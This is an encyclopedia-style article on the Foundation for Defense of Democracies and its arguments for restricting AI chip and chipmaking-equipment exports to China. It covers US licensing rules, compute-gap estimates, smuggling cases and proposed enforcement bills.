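# The Foundation for Defense of Democracies on AI chips and export controls against China

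## The foundation, its analysts and the chip rules at issue

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that publishes research on foreign policy and national security. It specializes in sanctions, especially those on Iran. In the 2020s it also began advocating for keeping advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

FDD began in 2001 as Emet, the Hebrew word for truth. In its first filing for tax exemption, it stated its purpose as improving Israel's image in North America and the public's understanding of Israeli-Arab relations. It broadened that mission after the September 11 attacks, and in later filings it described its work as research and education on international terrorism. It came to specialize in Iran. From 2008, its Iran Energy Project looked for ways to deny Iran profits from its energy sector, and in 2013 FDD and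 the consultancy Roubini Global Economics published research on a "golden loophole" through which Turkish gold exports paid for Iranian energy. FDD's chief executive, Mark Dubowitz, later testified as an expert on sanctions on Iran at the New York trial of a Turkish banker. FDD took in $23.9 million in 2023 and spent $25.4 million.

### Who does the chip work

Analysts in several FDD units write about chips, and the foundation has no separate chip department. They write as China hawks, meaning they favour confronting the Chinese government and restricting its access to US technology.

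Matt Pottinger chairs the China Program. He reported from China for Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, fought in Iraq and Afghanistan as a Marine, and then spent four years in senior posts on the National Security Council staff, according to The Cipher Brief's biography, *Matthew Pottinger*. He was already chairman when he testified to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in February 2023 (Pottinger 2023). Craig Singleton, a former US diplomat, leads the programme, where Jack Burnham is an analyst.

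Singleton is senior director and senior fellow of FDD's China Program and does not belong to its cyber centre. He gave the Senate that title in *Combatting PRC Illegal, Coercive, Aggressive, and Deceptive Behavior in the Indo-Pacific* (Singleton, 2025), and CEPA's 2026 profile, *Craig Singleton*, has the same one. He is easy to place in the cyber centre because he writes so much about technology. FDD's layout may add to the confusion, since according to its *China Program*, the programme's experts work inside the foundation's three "centers on American power", which include the cyber centre.

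Mark Montgomery and Leah Siskind work in that centre, the Center on Cyber and Technology Innovation. Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, was its senior director according to a 2024 FDD staff list. Josh Birenbaum works in the Center on Economic and Financial Power, which studies sanctions and other economic tools and so is closest to FDD's earlier work.

FDD executives formed FDD Action as a separate organisation in September 2019, and it registered as a lobbying body that November. The split follows US tax law. As a 501(c)(3) charity, FDD can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it may not campaign for candidates and may lobby only as a minor part of its work. FDD Action is a 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit but cannot offer the deduction. So an FDD analyst can argue in print that chip sales to China are a mistake, while FDD Action urges members of Congress to pass particular bills.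 In April 2026, for instance, FDD Action (2026) endorsed 15 export control bills the day before a House committee took them up.

### Chips, compute and chipmaking machines

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs the best-known ones, and AMD is its main American rival. Neither company manufactures its own chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 dispute.

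A country that cannot buy such chips can try to make them, but it needs chipmaking equipment (called semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME, in US rules). The hardest machines to replace are the lithography tools, which print circuits on silicon with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can draw much finer lines in one pass. A factory with only DUV machines can draw somewhat finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and has never been allowed to sell them to China. Its best DUV machines are the immersion type, which put water between lens and silicon to sharpen the image. McGuire (2026) points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI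 Chip Smuggling?* that these still go to China.

Chip rules inherently leave open one workaround, distillation, in which a developer trains a new AI model on the outputs of an existing one. The developer can copy some of the existing model's abilities this way with far less compute than the original needed.

### How a chip control works

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets BIS change the rules immediately, without first publishing a draft or taking public comment, and BIS has done so repeatedly.

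The process starts with a list. BIS gives each controlled product a number (3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them) and defines it by performance, so that a new model name does not get a chip off the list. The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000. BIS also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so its rules apply to factories in places like Taiwan.

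When an export needs a licence, the seller applies for it. Whether a licence is needed can depend on the destination, where the buyer has its headquarters, the intended use, or whether the buyer is on the Entity List. This is the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which the agency often refuses.

BIS decides on license applications together with other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. An application's chances depend heavily on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial," the application is rejected unless the company can show why it should be approved, and few companies apply. Under "case-by-case" review, an application has a real chance. BIS moved the H200 from the first standard to the second, which was a large change in policy even though the chip stayed on the control list.

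The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets detailed conditions for an easier licensing standard. The standard covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, is just under the first limit. The seller must certify that the exports will delay no American order, that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory has tested a sample. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Oddly, the easier standard applies only to users located in China or Macau, so a Chinese company seeking the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

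After the sale, the risk is diversion, in which a controlled product moves to a buyer or country for which it had no licence. Smuggling is the criminal form. By FDD Action's account, the civil fine can reach $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, and the government has five years to bring a case. Wilful violations can also mean prison. BIS can add a foreign offender to the Entity List through a vote by a committee of several departments. These penalties don't help if nobody knows where the chips went, and BIS has few people abroad to check that exported chips are where their licences require. This is why there is interest in location verification, a technical check that a chip is still in the country to which the seller shipped it.

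### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The current controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration issued a single rule restricting advanced chips, the computers built from them and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly, which put them just outside the rule's definition of a restricted chip. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those versions too. The October 2023 package also extended licensing requirements to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate, and added 13 more Chinese entities to the Entity List. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) followed in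 December 2024 and covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its TPP is only about 2,400, but it has plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and let them resume about three months later. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the reversal as quiet. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that "approved customers" in China could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. BIS changed its license review standard in January 2026. In the announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".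 Pottinger and others at FDD opposed the decision.

BIS approved exports quickly, but the chips were slow to arrive. By 11 May 2026 it had cleared 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to a House committee report covered in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Yet in mid-July Kessler told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China was holding up the shipments. It wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it didn't let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent until August, under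 its own import licences, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia then stopped its shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to ship more, but she gave no reason. According to the same report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold. Either way, the number of licences granted is a poor guide to how much compute China has received.

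The largest tightening of export controls in Trump's second term came in the same week and concerned chips that never enter China. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips they were barred from buying by using them over the internet in data centres in places such as Singapore or Malaysia, a practice known as remote access. The immediate cause of the change was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers in this way. It had received billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because, as McGuire explains, it was a Singaporean firm on paper.

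Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That works out at about 760 H200s, so small customers can go on renting. Data centres already above the line have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the rest: licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, tighter checks on who orders chips from foreign factories, and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. (The law firm abbreviates the factory checks, "foundry due diligence", to FDD. They have nothing to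 do with the think tank.)

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is an unusual arrangement. On 20 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. Three days later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List.

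As of early December 2026, China cannot buy Blackwell chips. It can in principle buy H200s, but Nvidia no longer ships them. It can rent only modest amounts of American compute without a licence, and it can still buy immersion DUV machines. Congress is considering bills that would change some of these rules, and FDD Action has endorsed several of them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) models two scenarios. If Trump strikes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, Rhodium expects the United States to have three to five times China's compute in 2030. If Washington strictly enforces the controls and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio ranges from five to seventeen, depending mostly on how many chips China manages to make for itself. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is more likely than either.

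### How FDD came to chips

FDD came to the subject through its work on the Chinese military. In May 2021 it published *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion*, by Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, on the Chinese policy of turning civilian technology to military use. Chips were part of that argument by January 2024, when *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might*, FDD's testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called them "dual-use linchpins, as essential to stealth fighters as they are to smartphones". But the hearing was about money, and all five recommendations in the testimony concern American investment in China, not the sale of chips.

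The testimony reads like the work of people who have spent years on sanctions. It mainly criticises a Treasury blacklist of companies tied to the Chinese military, which had only 68 names and had gained none since December 2021. FDD argued that listing firms one at a time is slow because Chinese companies hide behind subsidiaries and shell firms and Beijing has made corporate records harder to get. The problem would be familiar to anyone who had followed Iranian oil money through Turkish gold dealers, and Megaspeed was later a fair example of it. FDD proposed writing rules for whole sectors instead.

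It is hard to say how much FDD's Iran work shaped its chip work. The testimony never mentions Iran, and the resemblance could have other sources. Pottinger and Singleton came from the National Security Council and the diplomatic service, not from sanctions enforcement. The October 2022 controls, issued fifteen months before the testimony, already covered all of China and defined chips by performance, so FDD did not invent the sector-wide approach for chips. FDD most likely brought a habit of looking for evasion to an existing policy. The bills that FDD Action now backs fit that reading, because they address shell companies, penalties and enforcement staff.

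## The argument for denying China advanced chips

FDD's argument against selling advanced chips to China has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute decides which country leads in AI.
2. The leader in AI gains military and economic power.
3. The United States and its allies control the supply of compute.
4. Therefore, selling advanced chips to China gives the advantage away.

Pottinger (2026) made the fullest version of the argument in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, five weeks after Trump approved H200 sales to China. He compared the sales to giving China the propulsion systems that keep American submarines quiet. He expected the chips to help the Chinese military with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones, biological warfare and much else, and to help subsidised Chinese companies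 compete with American AI developers and cloud providers.

Pottinger treats compute as one of five inputs that matter, along with engineers, data, cheap electricity and good applications. He thinks China is doing well in most of the others but lacks advanced chips, and he calls that shortage the "central bottleneck". This is easier to defend than the claim that compute decides everything, because a shortage of chips alone can hold China back as long as it has plenty of the other four.

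He gives the military premise less support. He lists ten military uses but doesn't explain which of them need large numbers of H200s. Triolo, a critic of the controls who works for the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, writes in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that he sees no evidence that any military has a generative AI model that would be decisive in a future war. He was writing in early 2026, before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that is good at finding security holes in software.

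FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) summarizes an April briefing by Singleton and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank. They said Chinese models could not yet match Mythos, and estimated that each running copy of it needs 25 to 50 Nvidia B200s, which cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.75 million. Cyber warfare probably supports the military premise best, because the link between compute and a useful weapon is fairly direct there.

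### Pottinger's three myths

Pottinger spends most of the testimony disputing three beliefs he calls myths. The first is that China has almost caught up in chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind America".

Pottinger responds with evidence from China. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies. In December, Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. At a conference four days before the testimony, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said China had at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years because it was short of compute. Yao Shunyu of Tencent blamed production capacity.

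The developers' remarks are better evidence than the subsidies, since Beijing would want to subsidise chips whether it was slightly or far behind. But Alibaba and Tencent wanted to buy the H200, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage.

The second myth is that the United States can make China dependent on American chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan on the thinking behind exports: "Winning the AI race = market share." The theory is that if Chinese companies build on Nvidia's chips, Beijing will lose interest in making its own.

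Pottinger calls it fantasy to think that China would stop pursuing its own chips if it could buy Nvidia's. He quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said that China would continue even if it imported Nvidia's chips. Pottinger adds that China has already spent at least four times what Congress appropriated for chips in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The Act provided about $53 billion, so his claim is true only if he counts the $70 billion that Beijing had just set aside. Still, spending on that scale suggests that China doesn't intend to give up.

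Beijing's behaviour has mostly supported his view. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, cites reports that Chinese authorities told state-funded data centres in November 2025 to use domestic chips and discouraged H200 purchases in January 2026. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, had interpreted China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That looks less likely now, since Washington offered better chips and Beijing held them up for months.

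These events also weaken Pottinger's conclusion, however. If Beijing turns the chips away, permission to sell them gives away less than he feared.

Pottinger doesn't address a better version of the dependence argument, which concerns programmers. AI developers who use Nvidia's software, CUDA, expose its weaknesses and so help Nvidia improve it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, points out that export controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, which could help Huawei improve CANN in the same way.

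The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has begun shifting to Huawei's Ascend chips, releasing support for them in six software libraries on 30 September 2026. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, perhaps by 2027. Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese explains part of the shift, but the export controls probably explain part of it too.

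Pottinger considers the third myth, that America has already lost, the most dangerous. He names nobody who seriously believes it, and critics like Triolo and Castro don't. He mainly uses it to introduce his recommendations that Congress reverse the H200 decision, close the loopholes through which China gets compute, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. In July, Burnham (2026) repeated the recommendation about equipment.

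Meanwhile, Pottinger would let China spend its money. He compares this to Ronald Reagan's missile-defence research in the 1980s, which he says rattled the Soviets. The comparison works only if China spends hundreds of billions and still finishes no better than second.

### The size of the compute gap

The April briefing included shipment figures for 2025: about 5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Pottinger, citing McGuire, puts the best American chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best. Together these give a rough ratio of the compute that the two companies shipped:

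(5,000,000 ÷ 800,000) × 5 = 6.25 × 5 ≈ 31

So Nvidia shipped about 31 times as much compute as Huawei. This is only an illustration, because Nvidia's total includes chips sold outside the United States and both countries have other chip designers. The fivefold figure also compares each company's best chip, not its average one. The figure of 5 million is probably too high for Blackwell alone, because McGuire uses a total of 4.5 million Nvidia chips for 2025 and cites a report that only 80% of Nvidia's chips that year were Blackwells.

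McGuire's own calculation, which also assumes 800,000 Huawei chips, gives Huawei about 5% of Nvidia's compute, or a ratio of 20 to 1. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) rate the Ascend 910C at about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip often used for comparison, and the main Blackwell chips at about 2.5. Each Blackwell chip is therefore worth about 3.3 Ascend 910Cs. Using 3.3 instead of 5 in the calculation that gave 31 to 1 lowers the ratio to about 21 to 1, so 20 to 1 is a safer figure for 2025.

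The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is widening. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined compute of 880,000 H100s, about 25 times less than Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei also depends on foreign parts for many of these chips. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind of memory, and the rest use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is good evidence that the United States and its allies control the supply.

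It also shows that a sale that is fairly small for Nvidia could add a lot to China's computing power. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the roughly 880,000 H200s and similar chips that BIS had cleared by May 2026 would have given China about as much compute as Huawei's entire production for the year. They would have been less than 4% of Nvidia's output. China has received far fewer, but the comparison supports FDD's conclusion better than anything in Pottinger's testimony.

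### Whether compute decides who leads

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the shortage. Cottier and Bye estimated its power supply from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then inferred which Huawei chips would have filled the buildings. They estimated that it held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028.

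China does seem to have the buildings and the power, although two sites can't represent two countries. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. China therefore has more than 40% of the American capacity, but its leading chip designer makes only 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Chips seem to be the bottleneck, as Pottinger claims.

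Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that since January, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had been four months behind the best closed models. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

Four months is a surprisingly short lag. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate that each year better algorithms let developers get about three times as much out of the same compute. At that rate, a developer with one twenty-fifth of the compute would need about three years to match a given model.

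Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers don't rely only on Huawei's chips, so the ratio between Huawei and Nvidia differs from the ratio between a Chinese developer and an American one. Chinese developers have Nvidia chips from earlier years, and until November 2026 they could rent more abroad without a licence. They also learn from published research and from distillation. But each of these lets a developer stay close to the lead without having the most chips, so the first premise is too strong as it stands.

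The number of users follows compute even less closely. By FDD Action's own figures, Chinese models rose from about 1% of global use in 2025 to about 30% in 2026, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. Fedasiuk told the briefing that the AI competition is four races: for the best model, for adoption at home, for users around the world, and for resilience to shocks. He thought compute connected all four, but his figures suggest that it matters most in the race for the best model and much less in the race for users.

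In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Over two hours the system typically started answering in 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second for each stream, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That is fast enough for a commercial service. Caching contributed to the speed, because the system didn't have to process most of the input again.

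Running a model is also easier than training one, which can require tens of thousands of chips to work together. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei can now replace Nvidia for some of the work of running models, but DeepSeek's announcement isn't evidence that it can do the same for training.

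### Friction and time

Controls evidently don't stop Chinese AI. Singleton told the April briefing that Congress should ask whether they create "strategic friction for Beijing and strategic time for the U.S." rather than expect perfection.

This is a sensible reply to anyone who takes each new Chinese model as proof that the controls have failed. But almost any control would meet this standard, because almost any control causes some friction. To apply it, Congress would need to know how long a control delays China and what it costs, and Triolo complains that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 rules. The four-month lag is one rough measure of the delay, though nobody knows how much of it the controls caused.

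Critics and supporters of export controls disagree less about the facts than their rhetoric suggests. An article from the think tank CEPA dismisses the controls as a long-term solution but accepts that they may offer "a temporary head start". CSIS, which favours controls, thinks they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

The main disagreement is over how much the time gained by the controls matters. Pottinger believes that transformational abilities are emerging now, in which case even a few months could be decisive. If the benefits of AI come mostly from decades of ordinary use, a few months at the frontier matter little, and the drawbacks of the controls matter more.

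### Self-reliance

The most common objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that the controls led Beijing to speed up its efforts, and Triolo adds that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment now compete with American ones abroad. Singleton and Fedasiuk replied that Xi's drive for self-reliance came before nearly all the American controls.

They are right that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls, but the controls could still have sped it up. CSIS reports that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

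The briefers' better answer was that controls force China to use weaker substitutes and slow its progress. The evidence supports this for the rest of the decade. Epoch AI calculates that even under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. The 2030s are harder to predict. Huawei plans to start stacking its circuits vertically in 2030 to compensate for its older manufacturing process, and China may eventually build its own advanced lithography machines. The controls will probably keep Chinese chips weaker for several years but make China a more capable competitor later.

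### Lost revenue

Another objection is that American companies need Chinese customers to pay for research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) accepts a ban on sales of advanced AI technology to the Chinese military but calls cutting companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls.

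Singleton and Fedasiuk answered that American and allied customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, so Nvidia loses little by not selling to China. This argument is convincing for AI chips in 2026, but it would not be if demand fell.

The argument from the chip shortage doesn't work for chipmaking equipment, because a shortage of Nvidia chips does not make up for the Chinese customers that American equipment makers have lost. Triolo's complaint about lost revenue is largely about these companies, and he cites a 2024 New York Fed study which found that export controls impose significant costs on the firms they are meant to protect. FDD wants tighter controls on equipment, so it needs a separate answer to his complaint.

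### Small and efficient models

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises the controls for a "hardware-centric approach to AI capabilities" that no longer suits the technology. The usual example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which cost about $5.6 million in chip time to train.

That figure covers only the training run. CSIS cites an estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers. CSIS also argues that AI companies use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to buy fewer chips. A company with more chips can use the same techniques on a larger scale, so efficiency does not remove the advantage of having more compute at the frontier.

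The briefers conceded, though, that most people don't need a frontier model, just as most drivers want a Toyota Corolla and not a Ferrari. They said a fairly small model on local hardware is good enough for perhaps 70% to 80% of a desk worker's job, and Chinese developers give such models away. They concluded that Washington must also prevent model theft and help allies adopt American AI. This is close to Chatham House's position that controls alone won't stop China.

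### Rare earths

FDD says the least about retaliation. On 4 April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. It expanded the scheme on 9 October and later suspended the expansion. Triolo blames American export controls for the restrictions and expects the threat to constrain US policy towards China for a decade. He notes that all American missile guidance systems contain rare earth magnets.

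The timing only partly supports him. The April licences came two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which were the more immediate cause. The October expansion is better evidence, because it came ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

At the April briefing, Singleton warned that bargaining over controls would turn a long-term advantage into a "short-term diplomatic giveaway". Fedasiuk wanted Congress to write the controls into law, which would strengthen the American position in negotiations. Neither refusing to bargain nor passing a law would reduce Beijing's control over rare earths. That would require other suppliers, which Triolo thinks are years away. A law could also make a confrontation harder to end, since the president would have less to offer in return for rare-earth magnets.

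## The proposals on smuggling, remote access and chipmaking machines

Writing the controls into law would not stop China from getting around them. FDD Action sees three weaknesses: poor enforcement, allied companies that sell China what American ones can't, and newer evasions such as distillation. The proposed remedies range from hiring engineers at BIS to stopping ASML from repairing machines that Chinese factories already own.

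### Smuggling cases and estimates

Jack Burnham of the China Program wrote about smuggling in FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). The day before, on 19 March, the Justice Department had unsealed an indictment of three people connected to the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder. Prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 the three conspired to send $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese customers through intermediaries in Asia. Prosecutors did not name the company in the indictment. When Burnham wrote, two defendants were awaiting trial and the third was a fugitive.

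The $2.5 billion is not the amount known to have reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that prosecutors explicitly put only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025, though they also allege that most of the rest went there. (Burnham gives $150 million for the same two months, which looks like a slip.)

Burnham also cites two smaller indictments from late 2025, one of them concerning $160 million worth of chips. He contrasts all this with Nvidia's earlier dismissal of smuggling reports as "tall tales". Burnham was right about the smuggling. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

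Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI compute was smuggled into China through 2025. In the first, its researchers added up publicly alleged cases, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. In the second, they multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each one probably sold. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

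The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

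### Whether evasion proves the controls matter

FDD Action disputes the view that smuggling shows the controls have failed. Under the heading "Evasion proves controls matter", it argues that Beijing would not need black markets if it could buy the chips openly.

Some evidence supports this. Smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20, and black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington allowed sales again. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. At those prices, a Chinese developer gets only half to two-thirds as much compute for its money.

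But although smuggling shows that China wants the chips, it doesn't show how much the controls slow China down. If smugglers supplied a third of China's compute, they partly defeated the controls. FDD Action itself cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, which seems to count against its claim that the controls work. The argument also fits any amount of smuggling, because a lot would show that the controls matter and very little would show that they are well enforced.

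A better test is to compare what China smuggled with what it would have bought. By May 2026 Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell roughly 3.5 million chips, about four times as many as BIS had cleared. Most of these would have been H200s, each with about as much processing power as an H100. The smuggling estimate for all years through 2025 is less than a fifth of the total requested. Companies may ask for more than they expect to sell, and Beijing might have blocked many of the chips. Still, the comparison suggests that smuggling replaced only a small part of what an open market would have supplied, which is a stronger argument for the controls than the one FDD Action makes.

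### Catching more of it

FDD Action wants the Chip Security Act, under which the Commerce Department would make companies keep track of exported AI chips, either by locating them or by monitoring inventories. One way to verify a location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so an answer that takes 10 milliseconds limits the distance:

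(200,000 km/s × 0.010 s) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A chip that answers a server in Singapore that fast can't be in China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow answer proves less, because ordinary network delays make a chip seem farther away than it is. If a chip stops answering, someone has to go and look for it.

That requires staff, and Burnham notes that BIS reportedly has too few. FDD Action endorsed three bills in its *Action Alert* (2026). One would let BIS hire engineers and AI researchers outside normal civil service rules, and another would post export control officers at American embassies and consulates to inspect shipments. The third would extend the time the government has to bring a case from five years to ten.

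FDD Action also supports larger fines and rewards for informants. The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise the maximum civil fine from twice the value of a transaction to four times, and the flat alternative from $300,000 to $1.2 million per violation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected in cases above $1 million. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, shows what these numbers mean. It paid a $252 million penalty over shipments worth $126 million:

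| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Present maximum fine | 2 × $126 million | $252 million |
| Proposed maximum fine | 4 × $126 million | $504 million |
| Lowest reward on the actual fine | 10% × $252 million | $25.2 million |
| Highest reward on the actual fine | 30% × $252 million | $75.6 million |

Applied Materials paid exactly the present maximum, so the cap may have limited the fine. For most smuggling, though, the chance of getting caught probably matters more than the cap. If BIS caught one violation in ten and always imposed the maximum, fines would average 20% of the value of the goods across all violations under the present cap and 40% under the proposed one. Catching two in ten under the present cap would also bring the average to 40%, and would stop some of the shipments.

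Large fines also work only on companies that can pay them. A front company with little money may close instead of paying. Its employees would then have little reason to inform on it, since their reward comes out of the fines the government collects.

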